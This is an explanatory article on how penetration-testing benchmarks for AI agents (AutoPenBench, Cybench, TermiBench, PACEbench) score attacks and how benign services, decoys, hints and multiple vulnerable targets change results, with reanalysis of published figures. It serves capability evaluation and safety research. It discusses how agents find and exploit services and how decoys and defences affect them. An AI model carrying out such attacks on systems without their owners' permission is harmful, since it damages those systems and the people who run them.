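# Testing AI agents on cyberattack tasks: how the number of vulnerable, harmless and decoy services changes the results

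## What is measured when an AI agent is tested on attacking a computer system?

Penetration testing is attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The work is slow and specialised, and since 2023 researchers have tried to get language models to do it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

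Some early systems only gave advice, and a person typed the commands and pasted the output back. An agent is a language model that runs the commands itself. It works in a loop, issuing commands through tools, reading the output and choosing what to do next. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. AI companies and government institutes test agents to learn how much harm a new model could do, while security firms want to know how much of the security testing that clients pay for it could take over. Both need to draw conclusions about real networks from test scores, and how much they can conclude depends on what the agent faced in the test.

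### One attempt, from address to flag

The target is usually a host, a machine on a network. A host runs services, programs that answer requests over the network, such as a web server or a database. The test's designers either build a weakness into a service or install a version of real software that has a vulnerability listed in CVE, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

The agent gets an address, or a range of addresses, and a goal in plain language. It begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which hosts and services exist and which may be weak. Then it picks a service and moves on to exploitation, which means using a weakness to gain access, data or control. An attempt can fail because the service is not vulnerable, because the agent guessed the wrong weakness, or because it guessed the right one but set a parameter wrongly. The agent may not be able to tell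 which from the output. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed exploit may return only a dropped connection. So the agent has to judge whether to keep trying or move to another service, and it has a limited number of steps, typically between 30 and 150.

Most designers score the attempt with a flag, a secret string that the agent can read only after it has broken in. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using flags: a program can check them without human judgement, and a model gets no credit for a hallucinated success. Other tests check whether the agent has gained control of the machine, or give partial credit. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes four successive outcomes: finding the weakness, triggering it, running unauthorised code on the target, and achieving an attacker's actual goal, such as copying data out.

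Questions used to award partial credit can also help the agent solve the task. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 professional-level tasks, has a guided mode that gives the agent a series of questions about each task. In one published example, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to name the file that held the weakness. The next question included the file's name, and the agent then captured the flag. Guided and unguided scores therefore measure different things, even on the same task.

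### Capture-the-flag tests and their assumption

Flags come from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), which security students and professionals use for training. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, distinguish two formats. Jeopardy-style events offer a list of separate puzzles, which are easy to score but not very realistic. Attack-and-defence events, in which teams protect their own network while attacking everyone else's, are harder to organise. AI tests mostly resemble the Jeopardy format. Of the 19 papers Happe and Cito reviewed, all but two tested agents on single hosts. All 19 reported success as a yes or a no, and six also analysed the steps along the way.

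Competition organisers have to guarantee that every puzzle has a solution, or the contest would be unfair. AI tests inherited this guarantee, so any target named in a test has a weakness. Liu and colleagues call this a "presumption of guilt". Under this guarantee, an agent never has to conclude that a service is sound, and it should always keep trying after a failed break-in. On a real host, where most services may be fully patched, an agent that does this uses up its whole budget on the wrong program. A test in which every target is vulnerable also cannot detect an agent that believes all services have weaknesses.

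In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what an agent could do in the real world. The guarantee is one reason. Another is that many CTF tasks are old and public, so models may have been trained on the solutions. The survey describes a 2026 benchmark, CTFusion, whose makers detected 71 instances of memorisation and found that success dropped by 29% once they removed them.

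### AutoPenBench, an early yardstick

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, 2025) contains 33 tasks. Twenty-two are small exercises of the kind found in introductory security courses. The other eleven use real CVEs from 2014 to 2024, all of high or critical severity and with a public exploit in the agent's toolkit. In most of the tasks, the agent starts without any details of the network and has to find the target itself, so the benchmark includes reconnaissance, but the search is designed to end at a single vulnerable system.

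GPT-4o, working alone, solved 7 of the 33 tasks (21%), including 6 of the exercises and 1 of the real CVEs. According to the published success rates for each stage of the 11 CVE tasks, the agent located the target in all 11, worked out which application mattered in 6, identified the weakness in 5, exploited it in 2 and retrieved the flag in 1. In a second version, a person who already knew the weakness split each task into smaller ones, and the agent solved 21 of the 33 tasks (64%), including 8 of the 11 CVEs. The model could therefore carry out many of the individual steps but often failed to combine them without help.

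These results also depend partly on chance. Gioacchini and colleagues ran two of the exercises ten times each, with the model's randomness set to its minimum. The agent solved the easy one every time, but completed the exploit in only four of the ten runs on the harder one.

### Counting repeated attempts

Because runs differ, many papers report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. For a single task the arithmetic is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of failing k times in a row is (1−p)^k, and

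pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

With p = 0.4, as in the harder exercise above, five attempts give 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. An agent that fails more often than not looks nearly perfect. (Researchers who have recorded n attempts, c of them successful, usually estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.)

The formula works for a single task but not for an average over many tasks. In *PenForge* (2026), an agent faced 40 real web vulnerabilities and succeeded in 20.5% of single attempts. With p = 0.205, the formula predicts a 68% success rate with five attempts, but the measured rate was 30%. This is probably because the agent solves a few tasks almost every time and most of them never, and repetition doesn't help with a task where p = 0. Fan and colleagues also found that gains levelled off on AutoPenBench, where a simple agent running the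 model Kimi K2.5 scored 52.5% with one attempt, 60.3% with four and 60.6% with sixteen.

Pass@1 measures how reliably an agent succeeds on a single attempt, and pass@k with a large k shows roughly which tasks it can solve at all. Pass@k matters more when an attacker can retry without consequence, since one success is enough, but pass@1 matters more when a failed attempt sets off an alarm, since the first try may be the only one. Comparing one paper's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is a mistake, and an easy one to make because papers tend to report both as "success rate".

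### How far the scores have moved

Later agents have scored well above the 21% reported in AutoPenBench. *xOffense* (2025) reports 72.72% on the benchmark with a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, after extra training on penetration-testing material. Without that training, the model completed 30.30%. Fan and colleagues reached 72.7% with Kimi K2.5 by letting the agent revise its own harness after each failure, with up to sixteen attempts per task.

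Those are open models, and the strongest closed ones have gone further on other tests. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on safety and capabilities, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Section 3 of a third party's online rendering of that card, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of a 35-task subset of Cybench at the first attempt, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of it. The test is saturated, meaning that the best models almost always solve it, so it no longer separates them. Gioacchini and colleagues describe their own exercises as less demanding than some of Cybench's, so it would be surprising if these models did badly on them. Similarly, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, took under an hour to solve each of the challenges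 that human participants had struggled with even when they had AI help.

It is harder to say how much of the rise is due to the models, because the harnesses changed too. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) compared harnesses on XBOW, a set of web-security challenges. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, the new harness solved 91% of the tasks in the best of three runs, against 61% for the best older harness. More elaborate harnesses do not always do better. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), unmodified Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 outperformed the purpose-built systems, while a rival coding agent with a weaker model hardly got past basic scanning. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) changed both model and harness between its two versions, and claims only that capability changed, without saying why. The same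 caution applies to many comparisons across years.

### Four changes that all go by the name of complexity

Once models score near the maximum on simple tests, testers need more complex ones. The environment can be made more complex in at least four ways, and these do not all change the score in the same direction.

In a hypothetical test, a host runs one service, a web application with a known weakness. The agent has the budget to work seriously on three services per attempt. It breaks into this application 60% of the time when it works on it seriously, so its score is 60%.

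Adding nine benign services, ordinary programs that have no weakness known to the designers and are not designed to deceive, makes the attack surface (all the points at which somebody could attack the system) look ten times larger. The part that an attacker can exploit has not changed. An agent that picks three services at random reaches the right one 30% of the time and succeeds in 18% of attempts. If its reconnaissance is good enough to put the web application among its first three choices every time, it still succeeds in 60%. The benign services test how well the agent chooses targets on a limited budget, since the exploit is as hard as before. Repeated attempts also make the effect harder to see. Five attempts bring the random picker's chance of at least one success back up to 63%, provided that its picks vary. An agent that picks the same three wrong services every time gains nothing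 from trying again.

Suppose instead that three of the ten services are vulnerable, each as easy to exploit as the first. If the goal is to get into any one of them, the task is easier than it was with a single vulnerable service, and the random picker now succeeds about 47% of the time. If the goal is to exploit all three, it succeeds in about 0.2% of attempts, because it must choose exactly the right three and then exploit each one. The host is the same in both cases and only the scoring rule differs. Adding vulnerable services can therefore raise or lower a score, and readers can't tell which to expect from a report that gives the number of vulnerable services without the scoring rule.

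A decoy is a service, file or credential that a defender plants to attract an attacker and mislead or expose it. A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a whole service or host. In the earlier example of one vulnerable service among ten, suppose one of the nine benign services is replaced with a honeypot that looks like the most promising target. The agent spends its first choice on the honeypot, has two left for the other nine services, and succeeds about 13% of the time. If touching the honeypot raises an alarm that ends the attempt, the agent never succeeds. Better reconnaissance helps an agent avoid benign services, but it may not help against a decoy, because the decoy gives the agent false evidence about which service to attack.

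The fourth change keeps the choice of target the same but makes the attack longer or adds defenses. Suppose the original host still runs its single service, but the flag is on a second host that the agent can reach only from the first. The agent must now break in, obtain administrator rights and move to the second host. If it has a 60% chance of completing each step, it succeeds in about 22% of attempts. This is close to the 18% success rate of the agent that had to find the vulnerable service among benign ones. The two results would look similar in a table, but that agent needs to select targets better, while this one needs to complete each step more reliably.

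Active defences, like long chains, can obstruct an agent that has already chosen correctly. For instance, a filter may block its exploit, or a defender may remove it from the network. A test can include one without the other. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several hosts where people can try attacks safely, are well suited to testing long chains. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore declines to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

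## Does adding harmless services to a vulnerable machine lower success?

On the hypothetical host with ten services, an agent that chose its targets at random lost most of its successes to the benign services, while an agent that chose well lost none. Finding out which of the two real agents resemble requires adding measured amounts of harmless software to vulnerable machines and counting the break-ins. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a benchmark called TermiBench. The one agent that succeeded often enough to show a trend did not get worse as the number of benign services increased, and with one model it got much better. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that existing agents can't cope with hosts that run many benign services.

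### How TermiBench works

Mai and colleagues started from the CVEs disclosed between 2015 and 2025. They kept the ones they could reproduce that affect free, open-source software and let an attacker remotely run code on the machine. This left 30 CVEs in 25 services.

The simplest tier has 30 hosts, one for each CVE, with nothing else running. Four further tiers have 120 hosts each, and every host in them runs one vulnerable service alongside one, three, five or seven benign ones, for a total of 510 hosts. The benign services come at random from a list of 14 common programs, such as mail servers, databases and remote-login services, which the team chose from large-scale scans of the internet. They stopped at seven because their data indicated that the vast majority of home computing environments run no more than that. (Most of the vulnerable programs are server software, so a limit taken from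 homes may be too low.)

The agent gets only a subnet (a range of network addresses) and has to find the host and identify its services itself. It succeeds if it obtains a system shell, a command line on the target. Mai and colleagues chose this criterion over capturing a flag because control of the machine is closer to a penetration tester's goal. They also recorded whether the shell had root (full administrator) privileges.

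The experiment used all 30 hosts with a single service and a random 50 from each of the other tiers, for a total of 230 of the 510 hosts. Each agent had five attempts per host, and a host counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeded (pass@5).

Mai and colleagues tested three agents. VulnBot (Kong, Hu and colleagues, *VulnBot*, January 2025) divides a penetration test among several cooperating model-driven agents. PentestGPT was originally built to advise a human tester, but Mai and colleagues ran an automated version. They built the third agent, TermiAgent, themselves. They ran each agent with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, and the 30-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.

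### Results by number of services

The table shows how many hosts each agent got a shell on in at least one of five attempts. The VulnBot row adds up its results with all four models, so each host counts four times.

| Agent and model | 1 service (30 hosts) | 2 services (50) | 4 services (50) | 6 services (50) | 8 services (50) | All (230) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, GPT-5 | 9 (30%) | 21 (42%) | 21 (42%) | 17 (34%) | 23 (46%) | 91 (40%) |
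| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 17 (57%) | 31 (62%) | 30 (60%) | 26 (52%) | 24 (48%) | 128 (56%) |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 12 (40%) | 20 (40%) | 21 (42%) | 29 (58%) | 36 (72%) | 118 (51%) |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-8B | 14 (47%) | 26 (52%) | 17 (34%) | 30 (60%) | 24 (48%) | 131 (57%) |
| VulnBot, four models | 6 of 120 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 27 of 920 (2.9%) |

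The tiers in the Qwen3-8B row sum to 111, but the stated total is 131. At least one figure is wrong, so the row can't be used to judge a trend.

PentestGPT is missing from the table because it never obtained a shell. In more than half of its attempts, it issued scan commands with a placeholder instead of the target's address. An agent that fails at this point would fail on any host, so its results don't show whether benign services lower success.

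VulnBot did succeed less often on hosts with more services. Its success rate was 4.0% on hosts with one, two or four services and 1.5% on hosts with six or eight. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats four models' results on one host as if they came from four different hosts, and because the study design didn't specify the split between four and six services in advance. Mai and colleagues point out that 21 of VulnBot's 27 successes came on hosts with one, two or four services, and they take this as a sign that VulnBot cannot rule out benign services. But 130 of the 230 hosts are in that group, so it would account for about 15 of the 27 successes even if the number of services made no difference.

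More than half of VulnBot's successes came with DeepSeek-V3, and those hardly decline as benign services are added. With this model, VulnBot broke into 2 of the 30 single-service hosts. If each CVE appears on four hosts in every larger tier, a random sample of 50 hosts from one tier would contain about three with one of those two CVEs. VulnBot broke into 5, 3, 3 and 2 hosts in the four larger tiers, roughly what one would expect if benign services had no effect. The decline comes from the other three models, which had 11 successes in total on hosts with up to four services and one on hosts with more. This is only slight evidence that benign services hurt a weak agent.

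TermiAgent shows no decline shared by all models as services are added. Across the three models with consistent figures, it broke into 42% of the single-service hosts, 48% of those with two, four and six services, and 55% of those with eight. The root-shell counts are consistent for all four models and similarly flat, at 19%, 27%, 21%, 24% and 24% from one service to eight.

So the claim that complexity lowers success does not hold for every agent when complexity means adding benign services. But the samples in the table are too small to show that benign services have no effect. DeepSeek-V3 scored 9 points lower on eight-service hosts than on single-service hosts, with an interval from 31 points lower to 14 points higher. GPT-5 scored 16 points higher, with an interval from 5 points lower to 37 points higher. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, warn against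 reading a non-significant result from a few runs as proof of no difference, and that applies to both results here.

### Why did one model do better with more services?

With Qwen3-30B, TermiAgent succeeded on 12 of 30 single-service hosts and 36 of 50 hosts with eight services, a difference of 32 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60)/30 + (0.72 × 0.28)/50, or about 11 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 10 to about 53 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. However, this is the most extreme row of the table, and choosing a row for that reason can overstate the evidence. The rise still needs an explanation, because harmless software shouldn't make a machine easier to break into.

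One possible explanation is that the eight-service hosts happened to have easier CVEs, since each tier has its own random sample. The appendix lists the 30 CVEs but not which of them were on the 50 hosts tested in each tier. If we assume again that every CVE appears on four of a tier's 120 hosts, and that Qwen3-30B always succeeds on the 12 CVEs it solved in the simplest tier and never on the other 18, a random sample of 50 hosts would give a score between about 30% and 50% in 95% of cases. Its score of 72% is far outside that range, so chance in the sampling can't account for the whole rise unless the CVEs are spread unevenly over the 120 hosts. Easier hosts should also have helped both models, but on the same samples DeepSeek-V3 fell from 62% with two services to 48% with eight, while Qwen3-30B rose from 40% to 72%.

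The background services may also not be harmless. Mai and colleagues call them vulnerability-free but don't report checking this. Redis and Samba are on both the benign and the vulnerable lists, presumably in different versions, and an attacker can get into even a fully patched program if its password is weak or its settings are unsafe. Any shell counts as a success, so an agent that got in through a background service would have received full credit. Conde and colleagues note that it is often impossible to know all the vulnerabilities of a realistic target in advance, and that an agent may find real ones missing from the answer key.

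If just one of the 14 benign programs gave the agent a way in every time, a host with seven benign services would include that program half the time, and a host with one would include it one time in 14. An agent that otherwise succeeds on 40% of hosts would then score about 44%, 53%, 61% and 70% on hosts with two, four, six and eight services. Qwen3-30B scored 40%, 42%, 58% and 72%. Between one service and eight, its root shells rose only from 20% of hosts to 30%, while shells with lesser privileges rose from 20% to 42%, as one might expect if the additional break-ins came through a different program. All of this is inference, and DeepSeek-V3 again fits badly, because with the same second way in, its score should have climbed to nearly 80%. Perhaps only Qwen3-30B tried that program, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this. A record of which service each shell came from would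 show whether the additional break-ins came through a benign program.

Best-of-five scoring could explain why the other rows look so flat, though it can't explain a rise. If harmless services cut an agent's chance on some host from 50% to 35% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in five would drop only from 97% to 88%. Mai and colleagues made 1,150 attempts with each model but report each tier's results only as pass@5, so pass@1 could have fallen without the reported results showing it.

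Agents do vary this much from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran each of several models 100 times against one unchanging machine with three vulnerable services. The open model qwen2.5-coder:14b exploited all three services in 25 runs, two in 36, one in 18 and none in 21. Claude Sonnet exploited all three in 61 runs and none in 31, most of which the study classes as API-error failures. At these rates, five attempts would give the first model a 76% chance of exploiting everything at least once and the second a 99% chance, so the gap between them would shrink from 36 points in single attempts to 23.

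Benign services might also not matter here simply because they are easy to tell apart from the target. Nearly all of the 14 benign programs are standard infrastructure, whereas most of the vulnerable ones are specialised applications, such as GeoServer, which publishes maps, or the workflow tool Langflow. An agent that finds six familiar services and one unusual one can reasonably guess that the unusual one is the target. Every host in TermiBench also has exactly one vulnerable service, so the presumption of guilt that Liu and colleagues criticise still applies to the host, though no longer to each service. An agent would have a harder time if some of the benign services were unusual programs too, but Mai and colleagues didn't test this. Placing the same CVEs in every tier would at least remove the problem of unequal hosts.

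### What TermiAgent's memory contributes

Harmless services can lower an agent's success even when it has time to try them all. Scan results, version lookups and error messages from each service add to the model's context, the text it uses to choose its next step. Language models tend to lose track of older information as the context grows, so an agent may overlook a promising version number it found an hour earlier or repeat an attempt that already failed.

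TermiAgent stores its notes as a tree. The host is the root, each service is a branch, and each branch divides into possible entry points and then into exploits. While the agent works on one service, it sees only the notes on the path from its current position back to the root, not its notes on other services. The system also lists which paths the agent has and hasn't tried, and can put the most promising ones first. One part of the agent plans the next goal from a brief summary of progress, and another writes the commands from more detailed notes.

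To measure how much selective memory contributes, Mai and colleagues switched it off and gave Qwen3-30B the whole tree at every step. TermiAgent then failed on 79 (67%) of the 118 hosts it had previously broken into. Nearly 20 of these failures were on hosts with eight services, more than in any other tier. Mai and colleagues take this as evidence that selective memory is critical on complex hosts with many services.

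The raw count is misleading, though, because the eight-service hosts also had the most successes to lose. Losing selective memory did proportionally less damage there. The agent lost a little over half of its 36 successes on those hosts, compared with about 60 of 82, or nearly three quarters, on hosts with fewer services. Hosts with four or six services can't account for all of those 60 losses. No tier lost more than about 20 successes, so at least 22 of the 32 on hosts with one or two services must have disappeared as well.

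The ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes) is therefore good evidence that selective memory helps, but weak evidence that it does so by helping the model deal with benign services. A single service evidently produces enough text to confuse the model. The same test would be useful with DeepSeek-V3, whose scores don't rise with the number of services.

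The running times fit the idea that an agent without such a memory wastes effort. On 18 TermiBench hosts that both agents broke into, TermiAgent's fastest successes took 12 minutes on average and VulnBot's took 63. On 12 capture-the-flag tasks that both solved, TermiAgent took 20 minutes and VulnBot took 18. But the TermiBench hosts differ from those tasks in several ways besides the number of services, and Mai and colleagues don't break the times down by tier.

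Besides its memory, TermiAgent has a library of ready-made exploits that gives it an advantage over VulnBot. The team packaged these exploits automatically from public code, with instructions for use. Without the library, TermiAgent's successes with Qwen3-30B fell from 118 to 83, still far more than VulnBot's 5 with the same model.

Because so much is built into the harness, changing the model has little effect or an unexpected one, so the scores can't be used to rank the models' abilities. TermiAgent broke into 137 hosts with a Qwen3 model of only 4 billion parameters, which would run on an ordinary gaming computer, and into 91 with GPT-5. (Mai and colleagues write that TermiAgent succeeded on over half of the hosts with every model, but 91 of 230 is 40%.) GPT-5 refused in only 11 of 1,150 attempts, so refusals don't explain its low score. In VulnBot, GPT-5 wrote longer and more complicated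 commands than DeepSeek-V3 did, and VulnBot's execution module couldn't handle them.

The TermiBench results also lack an important baseline, the simple agent that comes with AutoPenBench. Mai and colleagues never ran it on TermiBench because its design was too closely tied to its own benchmark. On the AutoPenBench tasks, that agent solved 22 of 33 with GPT-5, while TermiAgent's best result with any model was 15. Mai and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had seen the published solutions. Without the baseline, it is unknown how a strong model with plain tools would have done among benign services. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, complain that papers on penetration-testing agents often mix the effects of harness and model in this way.

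### Removing the hints

TermiBench differs from earlier tests both by adding benign services and by giving the agent almost no information. Mai and colleagues ran a separate experiment that changed only the information given to the agent, using the 33 single-service tasks that Gioacchini and colleagues had built for AutoPenBench.

The original instructions for those tasks often contain hints. The example that Mai and colleagues reproduce gives the agent a working username and password, the flag's location and the tool to use. They cut every instruction down to the subnet and the goal of obtaining the flag, then reran VulnBot and TermiAgent. The table shows the results beside the TermiBench scores for the same agents and models.

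| Agent and model | AutoPenBench with hints | AutoPenBench without hints | TermiBench, 1 service | TermiBench, 8 services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 33 (27%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 of 33 (45%) | 8 of 33 (24%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
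| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 33 (30%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

Removing the hints lowered all four scores by between a third and nearly three quarters, although the machines were the same. VulnBot with DeepSeek-V3 scored 18 percentage points lower without the hints, but only 3 points lower on eight-service hosts than on single-service ones. Most of the gap between VulnBot's AutoPenBench and TermiBench results therefore seems to come from what the agent was told, though a reader who saw only the 27% and the 4% could easily have blamed the benign services.

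The two benchmarks are only loosely comparable because their tasks differ. TermiAgent does better on TermiBench than on AutoPenBench without hints, probably because TermiBench consists entirely of known CVEs with public exploits, which TermiAgent's library is designed for, while AutoPenBench also includes exercises in cryptography and web security. The hint experiment may also have removed logins from the instructions that the agent could neither guess nor find. Any task that depends on such a login would become impossible, and the drop in success would then be weak evidence about the agent's skill at reconnaissance.

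*RangeFactory* (2026), a later benchmark, deliberately varies how much information agents get. It tests them on cyber ranges where they have to take over three hosts in succession. At the lowest of three information levels, they get an entry address and an objective. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds the target services, their CVEs and any passwords the agents need. Even with the additional information, the best model failed on nearly half of the ranges. Knowing which service to attack evidently doesn't guarantee success, at least in a long chain of attacks.

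### Newer models

The TermiBench study tested only models from 2025, the newest being GPT-5, released that August. The models that have since saturated Cybench would probably score higher, at least on the single-service hosts. The effect of harmless services on their success is harder to guess. A model that can keep track of a long context without help might succeed just as often with harmless services present, or it might use its extra persistence to keep attacking them.

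Mai and colleagues have released TermiBench, so other teams could test their own agents on all 510 hosts, but no results for newer models appear to be public. The researchers share TermiAgent only on request and under a use agreement, which makes its unexplained rise in success with Qwen3-30B harder for outsiders to check.

Recent results on other machines with many services don't show whether adding harmless ones lowers success. Every version of the agent tested in *Big Enough to Break Out* broke into Metasploitable 2, a public practice machine with several independent vulnerable services. An agent that picks a service at random on such a machine may well pick a vulnerable one.

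## What happens when several targets may be vulnerable and the agent is not told how many?

Every TermiBench host had exactly one vulnerable service. A real network may have several or none, and an attacker doesn't know the number in advance.

### One way in, or all of them

As on the hypothetical host with ten services, extra weaknesses raise or lower the score depending on the scoring rule, even when the agent has time to work on every service. If the agent breaks into each of k vulnerable services with probability p, independently of the others, it gets into at least one with probability 1 − (1−p)^k, which is the pass@k formula with services in place of attempts. It gets into all of them with probability p^k. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, these probabilities are 78% and 6%. A test can also measure the share of the vulnerable services the agent breaks into, which averages 40% for any k.

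When the agent gets several attempts, testers must also choose how to score them. With five attempts, the agent succeeds about 28% of the time if it must exploit all three services in a single attempt, and about 78% of the time if testers combine the break-ins from all five.

The formulas also assume that success on one service doesn't change the chance of success on the next, which is often false. In the hundred runs that *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reports for qwen2.5-coder:14b, the agent exploited 55% of the services on average. If its successes had been independent, it would have exploited all three services in at most 17% of runs and at least one in 91% or more. The actual figures were 25% and 79%. Some runs evidently go well or badly as a whole, perhaps because an early mistake affects the rest of the run.

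An agent that isn't told how many services are vulnerable also has to decide when to stop. If the agent in the example stops after its first success, it breaks into an average of 26% of the three services instead of 40%, even though it is equally skilled at exploiting them.

### How PACEbench varies the number of targets

Liu and colleagues built PACEbench, published in October 2025, to avoid the presumption of guilt. Its 32 tasks fall into four scenarios:

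- **Single:** 17 tasks, each with one CVE on one host. On a Chinese training platform, between 30% and 87% of human users solved the CVEs for which it publishes pass rates.
- **Blended:** 7 tasks, each with several targets that the agent can reach directly. It has to exploit as many as it can without knowing how many are vulnerable.
- **Chained:** 5 tasks with three CVEs each, in which the agent has to take over one system to reach the next.
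- **Defended:** 3 tasks, each with a simple weakness behind a different web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests that look like attacks. The firewalls were up to date and had no publicly known weaknesses.

The seven blended tasks come in three configurations. B1 has one vulnerable target and two benign ones, the code-hosting program Gitea and the publishing program WordPress. BK has three vulnerable targets and the same two benign ones. BN_1 to BN_5 each have three vulnerable targets and no benign ones. The paper calls the targets hosts, but its appendix describes BK and the BN tasks as sets of services on different ports, so each of these tasks may be closer to one host with several services.

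Liu and colleagues tested seven models with PACEagent, a harness that separates reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 80 steps on single tasks and 150 on all others. The total score weights the single and defended scenarios at 0.2 each, and the blended and chained ones at 0.3 each.

| Model | Single | Blended | Chained | Defended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
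| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.241 |
| GPT-5-mini (as printed) | 0.353 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.185 |
| o4-mini | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.118 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores evidently count flags, although according to the paper each task counts as either solved or not. The seven blended tasks contain 19 vulnerable targets and the five chains contain 15. The blended scores are multiples of 1/19, whereas scoring whole tasks would give multiples of 1/7.

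This also explains why GPT-5-mini's row adds up to 0.244 instead of the printed 0.185. Its chained score of 0.316 matches 6 out of 19, but no whole number of flags out of 15. If 0.316 is really the blended score, and the model captured one chained flag (0.067), the total is 0.185. In that case, GPT-5-mini did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the blended tasks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet pose a general threat in autonomous attacks, but they tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the stronger versions to save money. They also treat DeepSeek-R1's result of zero as an outlier, because the model responded extremely slowly and may have been refusing the tasks.

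### Why did scores fall from single to blended tasks?

All six models that solved any single-target task scored lower on the blended tasks, although a test that counts flags should give an agent of unchanged ability roughly the same score with three targets as with one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fall from 7 of 17 to 5 of 19 could easily be chance on its own, since a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 46-point fall to a 16-point rise. But it would be surprising for all six models to fall by chance, even though they faced the same tasks.

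Liu and colleagues say that benign hosts severely degrade the agents' reconnaissance and targeting, but their example doesn't support this. Several models exploited a CVE when it was on its own, and none exploited it in BN_4, where the paper describes it as "blended with benign hosts". According to the paper's appendix, BN_4 has no benign hosts and all three of its services are vulnerable, so benign software can't be why the models failed. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, likewise describes the blended scenario as networks "with benign interference", although only two of the scenario's seven tasks, with 4 of the 19 flags, contain anything benign.

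The choice of CVEs doesn't obviously explain the fall either. The blended tasks use 15 of the 17 single CVEs, and three of the easier ones appear more than once. Weighted by how often each CVE appears, the average human pass rate is about 65% for the blended flags and 62% for the single tasks. However, models may not find the same CVEs hard as humans do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven of the single CVEs. If it had solved the same seven in the blended tasks, it would have captured between 5 and 11 flags, depending on which seven they were. It captured 5, so its performance fell unless those seven were the ones that account for the fewest blended flags.

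The step limits are a more likely cause. An agent gets 80 steps on a single task and 150 on a blended task, but it has to divide the 150 among three to five services. That leaves an average of 50 steps per service in most of the blended tasks and 30 in BK. Matching the single tasks would require a limit of 240 steps for three services and 400 for five.

Agents may also stop too early, since PACEagent lets a model end an attempt by declaring that it has finished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores of 41% and 26% are almost the same as those of the hypothetical agent that exploits 40% of services but stops after its first success. Stopping early could therefore produce a fall of this size even without benign services. The similarity doesn't prove that Claude stopped early, especially as the benchmark allows five attempts. Counting the attempts that ended after one flag with steps left over would help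 settle whether it did.

For the open models, Liu and colleagues blame limited context. DeepSeek-V3 can hold 64,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and Qwen3-32B 32,000, against at least 128,000 for the closed models. Both often ran out of context and stopped. Three vulnerable services produce at least as much text as one vulnerable service and two benign ones, so the problem doesn't depend on benign services either.

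The harness also affects the scores. Liu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in CAI, an existing harness for security testing, as well as in PACEagent. They report that PACEagent scored 0.18 higher on single tasks, 0.05 higher on blended ones and 0.20 higher on chained ones. By subtraction, the model scored about 0.23 on single tasks and 0.21 on blended ones with CAI, a fall of only about 0.02. (These differences imply that PACEagent improved the total by about 85%, but the paper reports 65%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.) Much of the apparent effect of complexity may therefore come from PACEagent being better at exploiting single targets.

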